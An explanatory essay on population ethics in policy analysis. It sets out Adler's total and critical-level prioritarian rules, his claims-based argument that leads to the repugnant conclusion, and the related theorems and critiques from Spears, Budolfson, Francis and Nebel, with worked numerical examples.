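# Matthew Adler, Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson on population ethics for policy analysis

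## The question and the papers

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. It lies between moral philosophy and welfare economics. Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation*, observe that nearly all large policy decisions affect how many people will live and who they will be, not just how well existing people fare. Matthew Adler, a legal scholar at Duke University, has written on the subject since at least 2009 as part of a theory of how policy analysis should favor the worse off. The economist Dean Spears and the philosopher Mark Budolfson, both at the University of Texas at Austin, have written on it together, mainly asking how much policymakers need to worry about it.

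Climate policy is a common example, because cutting emissions changes how well future people live and may also change how many there are. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) note that warming may shrink the future population, for instance by raising mortality early in life. (An axiology is a ranking of outcomes from better to worse.) They also note that a larger population emits more carbon, so some people have proposed lowering fertility to cut emissions. An analyst who compares a strict carbon policy with a lax one may therefore be comparing two different populations. In *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues calculated the best emissions path for a society that wants more happy people and for one that wants higher average happiness.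 They concluded that how much population growth matters to climate policy depends importantly on which goal society has. Budolfson and Spears have since argued that such disagreements matter much less to real policy choices.

### Rules for a fixed population

Adler uses the social welfare function, a tool from welfare economics. An analyst describes each possible outcome of a policy and gives every person in it a number for lifetime well-being, meaning how well their whole life goes for them. The social welfare function is a rule that ranks the outcomes by those numbers. A year of poverty affects the ranking only through its effect on a person's lifetime well-being. In *Future Generations*, Adler (2009) defends this focus on whole lives by arguing that a human being normally remains the same person from birth to death, and that each separate person has a distinct moral "vote" on how the world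 should go.

The utilitarian social welfare function adds the numbers up. Prioritarianism, an idea that Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, trace to the philosopher Derek Parfit's work of 1991, first applies a function g to each number and then adds:

g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(u_N)

Here u₁ is the lifetime well-being of the first person, u₂ that of the second, and N is the number of people. The function g is strictly increasing, so any gain to anyone improves the outcome. It is also strictly concave, so the same gain counts for more when the recipient is worse off. If g is the square root, raising someone's well-being from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the sum, while raising it from 9 to 12 adds only about 0.46.

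The scale also needs a zero, which begins to matter a great deal once a policy can add people. Adler's zero is the well-being of a life exactly as good for the person as not existing. The 2009 article locates it with a thought experiment about whether a fully informed, rational and self-interested person would prefer a given life history to nonexistence, or the reverse. The philosopher John Broome denies that a life can be better or worse for someone than nonexistence, and instead fixes the zero by asking at what level it is neutral for a person to go on living.

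### When someone might never exist

The prioritarian formula above assumes that the same N people exist whatever the government does. Adler uses three imaginary people to show what goes wrong without that assumption. The last two rows of the table give the totals and averages.

| | Outcome x | Outcome y | Outcome z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Jane | does not exist | 1 | 4 |
| Sally | 10 | 10 | 10 |
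| Total | 15 | 17 | 18 |
| Average | 7.5 | 5.7 | 6 |

Here x can be read as the outcome if the government does nothing, and y and z as the outcomes of two family policies under which Jane comes into existence. Comparing y and z is straightforward. The same three people exist in both, and Henry loses 2 in the move from y to z while Jane, who is worse off, gains 3, so utilitarians and prioritarians both prefer z.

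Outcome x has no number for Jane, and one natural response is to leave her out of any comparison with x. Then y beats x, because Henry has 6 instead of 5. We already know z beats y. But x beats z, because Henry has 5 instead of 4. The ranking is circular, so a government that followed it could not name a best policy.

Comparing totals breaks the circle and puts z first and x last. Comparing averages also breaks it, but puts x first. The argument between utilitarians and prioritarians does not help to choose between totals and averages, because taking square roots before adding or averaging leaves both orders unchanged.

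Ranking populations by total well-being has an implication that Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and called the repugnant conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people who all have excellent lives, some far larger population would be better, other things equal, even though every life in it is barely worth living. For example, ten billion people with a lifetime well-being of 100 each have a total of one trillion, and any population of more than a trillion people at level 1 has a larger total. Ranking by average well-being does not favor the larger population in this case, but Budolfson and Spears note that it has undesirable implications of its own.

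A policy can also change who exists without changing how many people exist. Adler quotes the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who argued that a person's existence depends on the exact circumstances of conception. A large enough policy changes who has children with whom, and when, so it eventually produces an entirely different set of people. Suppose a government declines to limit population growth, and the result is a crowded, poorer world whose inhabitants still have lives worth living. None of them can complain that the decision made them worse off, since they would not have existed under the other policy. If we judged policies only by whether they harm particular people, we would have no objection to the decision.

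In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) describe the resulting practical worry. Reasonable people disagree so widely about how to value populations that we may not know which climate policy is right if we don't know which theory is right. The three authors think this worry is exaggerated.

### Present and future people

Adler came to these problems through the narrower question of whether a government should give less weight to people who live later. Climate economists often do this by multiplying each later generation's well-being by a discount factor. In a 2009 article, Adler rejected the practice outright for a fixed and finite population. Suppose an earlier person has a lifetime well-being of 50 and a later person has 100, and then swap the two numbers. Under discounting, the swapped version counts as better, although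 the two versions differ only in which level of well-being comes first.

In a second case, Jim's parents could have a child in the usual way, or they could freeze the fertilized ovum and wait sixty years. On Adler's view, the child would be Jim either way. Even if Jim and everyone else would be equally well off in both outcomes, a discount based on birth dates ranks one above the other.

One attraction of discounting is that, without it, the present generation might have to impoverish itself for the sake of richer descendants. Adler responds with a model in which two generations of equal size live off one stock of resources, and whatever the first generation saves earns interest for the second. If well-being rises in proportion to consumption, maximizing the undiscounted utilitarian sum requires the first generation to save everything and consume nothing. The prioritarian sum that Adler uses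 never has this result, because each sacrifice leaves the first generation worse off and so strengthens its claim to the next unit. If savings double in value and g is the square root, the first generation keeps a third of the stock on Adler's formula. As the priority for the worse off increases, its share rises toward two thirds, where both generations consume the same amount. The reply depends on the choice of g, though, because a function close to a straight line would still require very heavy saving. Adler accepts that cases like this one have to help settle how concave g should be.

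The possibility of extinction means that analysts cannot treat the population as fixed. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change discounted future well-being to reflect the chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy it. Adler and Treich object that catastrophic warming itself alters that chance, so a model should not treat it as given. They add that the date of extinction helps determine how many people ever live. An analyst who folds extinction into a discount rate has therefore taken an unstated position on how to compare populations of different sizes.

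Adler was much less sure about that comparison in 2009. Under Adler's prioritarianism, one outcome is better than another only by being better for particular people. If existing is neither better nor worse for Jane than not existing, then Jane's life doesn't count in the comparison between x and y, whether it is wonderful or hellish. To avoid this, Adler proposes that a life can be better or worse for a person than nonexistence. The analyst assigns Jane a zero in outcomes where Jane does not exist and counts the full difference between that zero and Jane's well-being in the others. This treats possible people the same as actual ones and preserves neutrality between present and future. Adler calls these conclusions "much less firm and definitive" than the ones for a fixed population, and concedes that the analysis behind them "might well founder on closer inspection."

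### The papers and their links

Most of Adler's work is about policy analysis in general. According to Duke Law School, his research covers the theory of prioritarianism and its use in climate, health and risk regulation. He also co-founded a research network on putting prioritarianism into practice. Spears is an economic demographer who has studied child health in India and directs the Population Wellbeing Initiative, a research group in Austin. Budolfson belongs to the same group and, according to the Institute for Futures Studies, holds posts in philosophy and geography.

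Seven works matter most here:

- 2009: In "Future Generations: A Prioritarian View," Adler argues for full neutrality between present and future people when the population is fixed, and tentatively for neutrality when it varies.
- 2015: In "Prioritarianism and Climate Change," Adler and Treich argue that climate economists should take prioritarian social welfare functions seriously alongside utilitarian ones, and should make their ethical choices explicit, including those about population size.
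- 2021: Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, prove that any plausible ranking of populations implies some instance of the repugnant conclusion.
- 2022: In "Claims Across Outcomes and Population Ethics," Adler takes up variable populations within a framework that ranks outcomes by the balance of individuals' claims.
- 2022: In their handbook chapter, Budolfson and Spears argue that uncertainty about population ethics presents no important problem for policymaking, and that a good theory need not avoid the repugnant conclusion.
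- 2024: Adler (2024), in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, argues that a ranking based on individual gains and losses in lifetime well-being can favor a more equal distribution, and that it leads to the repugnant conclusion if well-being is measurable.
- 2025: Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, a book on how governments should regulate deadly risks, turns in chapter 8 to cases that its main analysis sets aside, beginning with variable populations.

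The two sets of papers are only loosely linked. Arrhenius, Bykvist and colleagues placed the 2022 chapters side by side in *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, with Adler's as chapter 14 and Spears and Budolfson's as chapter 15.

Adler's 2024 article also cites a 2021 joint statement, "What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?", as evidence that a number of population ethicists no longer regard the conclusion as fatal to a theory. PhilArchive lists 29 authors, including Spears and Budolfson but not Adler. The statement is separate from the two-author proof of the same year, as Spears has noted in an online discussion.

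Adler thanks Spears and Budolfson in his 2025 book, in a list of several dozen people who commented on drafts or presentations or answered questions. This shows little more than that they had some contact with him.

They also share co-authors. The economist Marc Fleurbaey edited a handbook on well-being and policy with Adler and worked with Budolfson on the study of population growth and climate policy. David Anthoff wrote with Adler on the social cost of carbon, and with Budolfson and Spears on benchmarks for national emissions.

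No paper that Adler wrote with Spears or Budolfson has turned up. Adler's publication list from January 2026 (Adler 2026) names the co-authors of each work, and neither man is among them. The Population Wellbeing Initiative also names each paper's authors, and Adler is not among them. Budolfson's list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, and Spears's own list have no titles in common with Adler's. These two lists are weaker evidence, because Budolfson's mostly leaves out co-authors and Spears's never names them.

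## Adler's total and critical-level rules

In chapter 8 of his 2025 book, Adler extends the prioritarian sum to outcomes with different numbers of people. He starts by requiring the new rule to rank any two outcomes with the same number of people the way the fixed-population sum would, even if the people are different. This settles cases in which a policy replaces one set of people with another of the same size, but not cases in which the numbers differ. For those, he concentrates on two answers.

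Total prioritarianism: [g(u₁) − g(z)] + [g(u₂) − g(z)] + … + [g(u_n) − g(z)]

Critical-level prioritarianism: [g(u₁) − g(c)] + [g(u₂) − g(c)] + … + [g(u_n) − g(c)]

The number of people who ever exist in the outcome is n, and u₁ to u_n are their levels of lifetime well-being. The function g gives extra weight to the worse off, as before. The zero level is z, and the critical level, which supporters usually set above z, is c. The outcome with the higher sum is better. Without g, the formulas are those of total and critical-level utilitarianism.

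With a fixed population, the subtraction makes no difference because it takes the same amount off every outcome. With a variable population, it changes how much an extra person adds to the sum. Someone at exactly z adds nothing to the first sum, and someone at exactly c adds nothing to the second. Adler and Treich point out that without a subtraction, the ranking could depend on where the well-being scale happens to start. For example, two people at 5 have a larger total than three people at 3, by 10 to 9. If we add 10 to every number on the scale, the three people have the larger total, by 39 to 30.

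### How many barely good lives it takes

With g as the square root function, z = 0 and c = 4, we can compare ten people at level 100 with a larger population at level 1.

| Rule | Score of ten people at 100 | Score of each life at 1 | Lives at 1 that outscore the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| Total prioritarianism | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Critical-level prioritarianism | 80 | −1 | no number is enough |

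The square root shrinks 100 to 10 but leaves 1 unchanged, so total prioritarians reach the repugnant conclusion with about a tenth as many lives as total utilitarians. A critical level of 4 blocks it, because each life at level 1 makes the outcome worse. But enough lives just above the critical level can still outscore the ten excellent ones. A life at 4.41 scores 0.1, so 801 such lives are enough. Whether that is acceptable depends on how good a life at the critical level is.

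### Spreading well-being thinly

The 101 people at level 1 have about a tenth of the total well-being of the ten people at 100, and each is worse off than any of the ten. Critics object to prioritarianism favoring less total well-being spread over more people. Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, gives a less extreme case, on a scale where one unit is a year of good life. It is plausible that an outcome with ten people who have 49 good years each is better than one with five people who have 100 and five who have none, but much less plausible that it is better than one with five people who have 100 and nobody else. Yet the square-root sum is 70 for the ten and 50 for the five, whether or not another five people exist at zero.

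A critical level doesn't remove the problem. With c at 4, the ten people at 49 score 50 in total and the five people at 100 score 40.

Francis argues that prioritarians can't avoid the problem by saying that their theory covers only comparisons between the same people. Suppose one person is at 100 and another is barely above zero. Prioritarians think it would be better for both to be at just under 50, even though total well-being would be slightly lower. If they also reject thin spreading, they must think that the first person alone at 100 is at least as good as two people at just under 50. It follows that adding a second person with a life barely worth living makes things worse, even though the first person stays at 100.

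An egalitarian could explain this by pointing to the inequality between the two people, but prioritarians can't, because they care about how well off each person is in absolute terms. Supporters of critical levels accept that adding a barely good life makes things worse, but Francis has a similar argument that uses only lives above the critical level.

One reply is that we have no reliable intuitions about totals of well-being, particularly if the numbers come from a formal theory of choice under risk. Francis answers that this doubt would equally undermine the intuition that a gain of a given size matters more for the worse off. Another is to accept thin spreading and point to the advantages that come with it. For instance, total prioritarians can say that creating equal numbers of people at −x and x is worse than creating nobody, while total utilitarians must call it neutral.

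The second reply seems stronger, since every consistent ranking of populations has some unwelcome implication. How much prioritarians must accept depends on g. Francis expects many of them to think it better to raise two people from 1 to 20 than one person from 20 to 100. If they also think that adding good lives never makes things worse, they have to conclude that thirty billion people at 20 are no worse than ten billion at 100.

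### The price of a critical level

A critical level above zero gives a negative score to some lives that are worth living. Suppose we can add either one person at −5, whose life is worse than not existing, or ten people at 1. Under critical-level utilitarianism with c at 4, the first option scores −9 and the second −30, so adding the miserable person is better. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. A concave g makes the miserable life count for more, so it takes more mildly good lives to make the second option worse, but a large enough number always will.

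Francis finds this kind of result implausible, but allows that someone might reluctantly accept it to avoid the repugnant conclusion. The case for a critical level therefore depends heavily on how important it is to avoid that conclusion, and Spears and Budolfson deny that a good theory must do so.

The example uses the utilitarian version because −5 has no square root. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, a review of an earlier book by Adler, explains why this problem is hard to fix. Adler has favored the Atkinson functions, a family that includes the square root. They are attractive because changing the units of well-being, which multiplies everyone's well-being by the same number, never changes their ranking in a fixed population. Nebel proves that no prioritarian sum with this property can handle both positive and negative well-being. Brown (2007), in *Prioritarianism for variable populations*,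 had argued that the simplest form of prioritarianism fails when the population varies, and proposed several revisions.

An analyst could instead set zero at the worst level that anyone reaches under the available policies, so that no number is negative. But Nebel shows that a policy nobody would choose can then reverse the ranking of two others. Ann and Bob are equally badly off, and a government can either raise both by 1 or raise Bob alone by 3. On the new scale the outcomes are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the square-root sum is higher for the first. If a third policy would make both of them worse off by 100, including it lowers the zero point by 100. The first two outcomes become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the sum is now higher for the second.

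Critical levels conflict with invariance to units too. If c lies between 1 and 10, adding a person at 1 to a world with one person at 10 makes it worse. Multiplying both numbers by ten puts the extra person at 10, above the critical level, so adding them makes the world better. Nebel thinks well-being levels are quantities like lengths, so a change of units should convert the critical level too, and therefore doesn't treat the conflict as a refutation. If Nebel is right, this objection to critical levels fails, but so does Adler's main reason for preferring Atkinson functions.

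### Why Adler adds instead of averaging

Adler bases his case for summing on separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice should not influence the ranking. Average utilitarianism violates this principle. In his example, the choice determines only whether Antonio will exist at level 30. Each row of the table describes a different situation for Brayden and Cindy, who are unaffected.

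| Brayden | Cindy | Average without Antonio | Average with Antonio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 25 | 26.7 |
| 100 | 60 | 80 | 63.3 |
| 50 | does not exist | 50 | 40 |

Antonio's existence makes the outcome better in the first row and worse in the other two, although his life is the same in all three.

The argument for separability begins with policies that leave the population fixed. In those cases, utilitarian and prioritarian analysts can ignore everyone whose prospects are the same under every policy. They don't need to know how well off medieval peasants were, because nothing we do now will change it. If a policy may also change how many people are born, the peasants are still unaffected, and Adler sees no reason why analysts should then have to estimate their well-being.

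Analysts can keep ignoring the dead only if the underlying ranking of outcomes is separable, because a choice between outcomes that are certain is a special case of a choice between policies. Adler then relies on a theorem from population economics. Under some standard conditions, such as impartiality between people, the only separable extensions of utilitarianism and prioritarianism are those that subtract a constant from each person's score and add up the results.

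He grants that this argument could be outweighed if summing rules did much worse than their rivals in other ways, but he thinks they don't, since economists and philosophers have shown that no rule has every property they would like. One problem with averaging, Adler and Treich note, is that it counts adding a person with a terrible life as an improvement if everyone else's life is, on average, even worse.

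The argument works only for people who accept separability when the population is fixed. An egalitarian who thinks that the value of helping someone depends on how others fare may have to consider the dead whether or not the population is fixed. But non-additive rules can also give strange results when there are many unaffected people. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), one such rule then often ranks a tiny benefit to a worse-off person above an astronomical benefit to someone slightly better off.

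### Spears's theorems and an egalitarian challenge

Spears has reached the same family of rules through partly different arguments. Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, consider policies that affect people's chances of existing and how well off they would be. They prove three theorems, each showing that only an expected critical-level sum, with or without a concave g, satisfies a certain list of conditions.

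The first theorem assumes that if one possible person would have a better life than another, it is better for the first to have the higher chance of existing. The second assumes that we can ignore people who are certain to exist at the same level of wellbeing whatever we do. It also assumes neutrality about risks to population size, so that ten billion equally well-off people are just as good as an even chance of five billion or fifteen billion at the same level. The third assumes that a policy is better if it improves the prospects of everyone in a fixed group, and that the value of adding a life doesn't depend on the prospects of people it doesn't affect.

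Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, start from weaker assumptions about risk. Their main condition concerns people who are certain to exist, like Bob in this example with two equally likely states:

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 1, Bob 9 |
| State 2 | Bob 7 | Bob 1 |

The second policy is better for Bob, who has an even chance of 9 or 1 instead of 7 or 1, and it makes no difference to Ann. But expected average well-being is 4 under the first policy and 3 under the second. The three authors require the second policy to be better. They show that this requirement, together with a few other conditions, rules out every rule except the expected sum.

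These theorems give Adler further reasons to use a summing rule, but not to prefer a particular one, because they all allow the critical level to be zero or higher.

Egalitarians can reject all summing rules. Suppose two people each have an even chance of ending up at a well-being level of 1 or 0. Under one policy they always end up at the same level, and under another exactly one of them ends up at 1. Every summing rule makes the two policies equally good, because each person's chances are the same. Fleurbaey has proposed a rule that accounts for inequality in the final outcomes. For each outcome, the analyst finds the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution, and then takes the expected value of those levels. The first policy is better under this rule. Spears and Zuber reply that the same rule can make it better to give the higher chance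 of existing to the person who would have the worse life.

The theorems also assume that any two outcomes can be ranked. Some philosophers deny this for populations of different sizes, because they don't think we can identify a single critical level. Gustafsson and colleagues object that such views would leave us unable to prefer climate mitigation to severe warming, since different people would exist in each case. That objection seems too strong, because someone who accepts a range of critical levels can still rank two outcomes whenever every level in the range yields the same ranking.

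### When existence is a matter of chance

Governments rarely know who will be born. Adler therefore scores each policy by going through the people it affects and the lives each of them might have:

Score = sum, over affected people and their possible lives, of p × [g(u) − g(z)]

Here p is the probability, under that policy, that the person exists and has that life, and u is the well-being of that life. The critical-level version replaces z with c. The chance of not existing adds nothing to the score. Analysts can leave out anyone whose chance of existing, and prospects if they exist, are the same under every policy.

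Suppose one policy gives a possible person a 0.2 chance of existing at well-being level 100, and another guarantees that the person exists at level 9. With g as the square root and z at 0, the total rule scores the first policy at 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the second at 3. With a critical level of 4, the first policy scores 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6 and the second scores 3 − 2 = 1. The order reverses because the critical-level rule subtracts 2 when the person is certain to exist, but only 0.4 when the chance is 0.2.

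These formulas apply g to each possible life before averaging over the probabilities. Some prioritarians prefer to average first and apply g to each person's expected well-being. Adler and Treich observe that this second approach is hard to extend to variable populations, since it isn't obvious what expected well-being to assign to a person who might never exist.

Their 2015 formula was more general than the one in the book. It let a planner apply a further function to the sum in each possible state of the world before averaging. A concave function would make the planner especially averse to catastrophes that affect many people at once. But it would also violate separability, so Adler's argument about the dead counts against it.

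### The choice Adler leaves open

In 2015, Adler and Treich leaned toward a critical-level rule. They noted that a critical level above zero avoids both the repugnant conclusion and the main faults of averaging, and they called their formula for it a "plausible master formula." They considered where to set the level a further ethical judgment.

Adler endorsed a total rule in 2009, so Nebel reads the 2015 article as a change of mind. In his 2024 article, Adler examined a ranking by individual gains and losses. This ranking can lead to the repugnant conclusion, which a critical level above zero is meant to avoid. In the 2025 book, Adler calls the choice between the two rules "significant and contested" and remains agnostic. He says he doesn't have to choose because both rules extend his fixed-population method equally smoothly.

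The choice between the total and critical-level rules can matter even when a policy creates nobody. Later in the chapter, Adler considers counting lifetime well-being only from about age five, with the pleasures and pains of infancy counted separately. Suppose a government can save either a one-year-old or a ten-year-old, and the child it saves will live to 70. Many people think it should save the ten-year-old. Saving the infant adds one more person to the main sum, so a critical-level rule subtracts the critical level c once more. If c is higher than the ten-year-old's well-being so far, and infancy has a small enough weight, it is better to save the ten-year-old. Under the total rule, saving the ten-year-old is never better when both children's lives are worth living.

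## Adler's argument from individual claims to the repugnant conclusion

The 2025 book does not favor either the total or the critical-level rule, but Adler's work on individual claims excludes a critical level above zero. Adler starts from the idea that outcomes are better or worse only because of what particular people gain or lose. Adler set out the claims framework in a 2012 book, applied it to population ethics in the 2022 handbook chapter, and refined and extended it in the 2024 article.

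### How claims work

A claim is a relation between one person and two outcomes. Someone who is better off in z than in y has a claim to z over y. Someone who is equally well off in both has a null claim, and someone whose lives in y and z are not comparable has an incomparable claim. Well-being alone determines the direction of a claim, while its strength depends on how much the person stands to gain and how well off they would be without the gain.

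In the family-policy example, Henry has a claim to y over z because he would gain 2 from a starting level of 4. Jane has a claim to z over y because she would gain 3 from a starting level of 1. Sally has a null claim. Jane's claim is stronger than Henry's because she would gain more and starts lower, so z is better.

Adler uses four rules to get from claims to a ranking:

- Two pairs of outcomes with the same pattern of claims rank the same way.
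- If someone has a claim to one outcome over another, it is better unless someone else has an opposing or incomparable claim.
- If two people have opposing claims and nobody else gains or loses, the stronger claim decides. Equally strong claims make the outcomes equally good.
- If two people have incomparable claims because they trade places between the outcomes, and nobody else gains or loses, the outcomes are equally good.

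None of these rules directly weighs many small claims against a few large ones. Adler reaches those cases by linking a series of simpler comparisons.

Each person has only one claim between two outcomes, and it reflects their whole life. If April would be happier in youth but less happy in middle age, the two changes offset each other within April's claim. If April would be happier but Barry would accomplish less, there are two claims to weigh.

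It is less obvious that a person's starting level should affect the strength of their claim. Adler has the intuition that if two people would gain equally, the worse-off person should get the benefit. He also thinks it would be arbitrary to count differences in well-being and ignore levels. Many economists have compared levels while refusing to compare differences, but he knows of no one who does the reverse. He concedes that counting only the size of the gain is also plausible, and that this would turn the framework into utilitarianism.

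Adler leaves out how deserving people are because including it leads to contradictions. Suppose Ann has a well-being of 10 and Bob has 5 in one distribution, and the reverse in a second. Suppose also that an outcome is better if the more deserving person has the 10. Then the first distribution is better if Ann is more deserving, and the second is better if Bob is. But people's choices affect what they deserve, so who is more deserving can vary between outcomes. In Adler's framework, only well-being determines the direction of claims, so changing who is more deserving without changing anyone's well-being makes no difference to how good an outcome is. The first distribution would then have to be both better and worse than the second. Those who want to reward desert can avoid this contradiction by rejecting the framework.

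### Comparing a life with not existing

Jane does not exist in outcome x, where Henry has 5 and Sally has 10. Adler again assigns Jane a level of zero there to give her a claim. Her claim to z over x is stronger than Henry's claim to x over z, because she would gain 4 from a level of zero, while he would gain 1 from a level of 4. Outcome y also beats x, because both Henry and Jane gain. The ranking no longer forms a circle, as it did when we left Jane out, and z is best.

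Many philosophers think this comparison makes no sense. If z is better for Jane than x, then x must be worse for Jane than z. But Jane doesn't exist in x, and someone who doesn't exist can't be worse off.

Gustaf Arrhenius, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Nils Holtug reply that, because Henry exists in both outcomes, "y is better for Henry than x" means that y would be better for him whether y or x came about. They take the corresponding statement about Jane, which compares z and x, to cover only the case in which z comes about, so it does not attribute any properties to Jane in a world where she doesn't exist.

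It is still odd that if the government chooses x instead of z, its choice is worse for nobody. *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), which Adler wrote with Holtug for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how a theory based on what is good for people can allow for this. A woman can conceive now and have a child whose life is barely worth living, or wait a couple of months and have a different, happy child. Conceiving now is not worse for the first child. But existing is better for the happy child than never existing, and this is enough to make waiting the better outcome. In the claims framework, each possible child has a claim to exist, and the happy child's is stronger because that child would gain more from the same starting point.

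Adler finds the reply persuasive but accepts it only provisionally. He writes that the issues are "very thorny" and that the comparison may turn out to be incoherent. But he thinks the incoherence is not clear enough to rule the comparison out from the start, so it is reasonable to explore what follows from it.

As he did in 2009, Adler argues that a theory based on gains and losses can't take account of added lives, however good or terrible, unless it compares existence with nonexistence. Without that comparison, everyone who exists in only one of two outcomes would have an incomparable claim. If ten people have wonderful lives in one outcome and ten different people have terrible lives in the other, neither outcome would be better. He calls this result "too counterintuitive to be believed."

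Outcomes can sometimes be ranked even when individual claims are incomparable. Suppose several reasonable measures of well-being disagree about whether each of two people is better off in x or in y. If the claims favor x on balance under every measure, x can still be better. Adler doesn't think this helps here, because those who reject comparing a life with not existing hold that no measure could rank the two. The philosopher Ralf Bader argues that a theory that rejects this comparison can still rank populations of the same size. Adler replies that its inability to rank populations of different sizes would be reason enough to reject it.

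This argument does not show that the comparison is coherent. People who reject the comparison can deny, as the leading theories in population ethics do, that whether one outcome is better than another depends on gains and losses. They can count a happy life as making the world better without saying that it is better for the person than not existing. Adler's argument for the repugnant conclusion then does not apply to them, although other arguments might.

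### Three axioms

Given this comparison, Adler argues that the framework supports three principles. The principles apply to everyone who exists in at least one of the two outcomes, and they place a person who does not exist in one outcome at the zero level there.

- **Pareto:** If everyone is equally well off in two outcomes, they are equally good. If someone is better off in one and nobody is worse off, that one is better.
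- **Anonymity:** Rearranging the same levels of well-being among people makes no difference.
- **Pigou-Dalton:** Moving some well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off person is an improvement, as long as the giver ends up above the level where the receiver started.

Only Pigou-Dalton depends on giving the worse off stronger claims, so Adler describes it as plausible and not as something everyone must accept.

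The table shows scores under three rules, with g as the square root, a zero level of 0 and a critical level of 4. In the starting outcome, Ann has 9 and Bob does not exist. Each later row describes an alternative, and the last three columns give the scores.

| Test | Ann | Bob | Should be | Total | Critical-level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting outcome | 9 | does not exist | – | 3 | 1 | 3 |
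| Pareto | 9 | 1 | better | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Anonymity | 0 | 9 | equally good | 3 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Pigou-Dalton | 8 | 1 | better | 3.83 | −0.17 | 1.91 |

Total prioritarianism passes all three tests because a person at zero adds nothing to the sum, just like a person who doesn't exist. We can therefore add the missing people at zero without changing any score and compare the outcomes as if the population were fixed. The ordinary prioritarian sum satisfies all three axioms when the population is fixed. The other two rules fail every test because a person at zero lowers the score in one and the average in the other.

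Supporters of a critical level can accept that Bob's life at 1 is good for Bob and still think that adding it makes the world worse. But this implies that an outcome can be worse even though one person gains and nobody loses, which the claims framework rules out. The Pareto axiom also rules out the sadistic conclusion, because it implies that adding people whose lives are worth living always makes an outcome better, and that adding people whose lives are worse than not existing never does.

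### The proof, with numbers

Adler proves that any ranking that satisfies the three axioms leads to the repugnant conclusion if well-being is measurable. His proof is general, but we can illustrate it by comparing ten people at level 100 with a larger population at level 1.

| Outcome | Compared with the previous row | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 100 | – | – |
| The same ten at 100, and 991 more people at 0 | Equally good | Pareto |
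| The same 1,001 people, all at about 0.999 | Better | Pigou-Dalton |
| The same 1,001 people, all at 1 | Better | Pareto |
| 1,001 entirely different people, all at 1 | Equally good | Anonymity |

The 991 extra people are as well off as if they did not exist, so adding them makes the outcome neither better nor worse. The next step spreads the total of 1,000 evenly over 1,001 people through many small transfers from the original ten to the others, each of which is an improvement. Raising everyone from 0.999 to 1 then benefits everyone. The last step replaces one set of people with another, which changes only who is at 1 and who does not exist. If betterness is transitive, the final population is better than the original ten.

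The same steps work for any number of excellent lives and any positive level of well-being, however low, as long as the second population has the larger total well-being. Under total prioritarianism with the square root as g, 101 people at level 1 were enough to outweigh the ten. The proof uses 1,001 because it doesn't assume any particular g, or even that the ranking is based on a sum of scores.

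The result follows even without priority for the worse off. If only the size of a gain matters, spreading the well-being evenly is neither better nor worse, but raising everyone to 1 is still an improvement.

In the equalizing step, each of the ten loses about 99 so that 991 others can gain about 1 each. Anyone who objects that such small gains can never justify such large losses has to reject either one of the transfers or transitivity. But this objection isn't specific to creating people. It would apply equally if all 1,001 people already existed, and in that case prioritarians accept the transfers.

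The step that adds 991 people at zero is more specific to population ethics. With a critical level of 4, the proof fails at this step because each added person lowers the score by 2. It also fails here under averaging. Rejecting the step in either way requires saying that the world got worse although nobody in either outcome is worse off. Adler considers the repugnant conclusion an important downside of his framework, but not necessarily a fatal one, and cites the 2021 joint statement in support. He says that those who do find it fatal should reject the framework.

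The proof also has a counterpart for bad lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both total utilitarianism and prioritarianism imply that a large enough population of people whose lives are slightly worse than not existing is worse than ten billion people in extreme misery. The population must be larger under prioritarianism, because prioritarianism gives severe misery extra weight.

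### When well-being is not measurable

The proof requires a single numerical scale that represents both levels of well-being and differences between them. Without one, there may be no way to say how many slightly good lives add up to an excellent one. Adler illustrates this with an example adapted from Teruji Thomas, in which each life has a knowledge score and a pleasure score. More knowledge always makes a life better, and pleasure matters only when two lives have equal knowledge.

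| Life | Knowledge | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| As good as not existing | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly good | 1 | 2 |
| Excellent | 10 | 10 |

The rule in the example first compares outcomes by a total prioritarian sum for knowledge, and breaks ties with a similar sum for pleasure. With the square root as g, each excellent life adds √10 − √1, or about 2.16, to the knowledge sum, so ten of them add about 21.6. Each slightly good life adds √1 − √1 = 0, so no number of them can match that total. The repugnant conclusion fails in this case, although the rule satisfies the Pareto and anonymity axioms and a version of Pigou-Dalton that applies to knowledge and pleasure separately.

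The rule ranks excellent lives above any number of lesser lives only if the lesser lives are no better than the zero level in knowledge. A life with a knowledge score of 2 and a pleasure score of 1 adds about 0.41 to the knowledge sum, so 53 such lives outscore the ten excellent ones. The rule also makes the smallest gain in someone's knowledge more important than any amount of pleasure, which would be hard to accept in health policy, for example.

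Adler offers the example to show that the proof can fail. He doesn't claim that the framework supports the special version of Pigou-Dalton it uses, and he leaves open when the repugnant conclusion follows without measurability. Analysts who use social welfare functions can rely less on this exception, because the prioritarian sum requires a number for each person's well-being. In his 2025 book, Adler assumes measurability throughout the discussion of variable populations.

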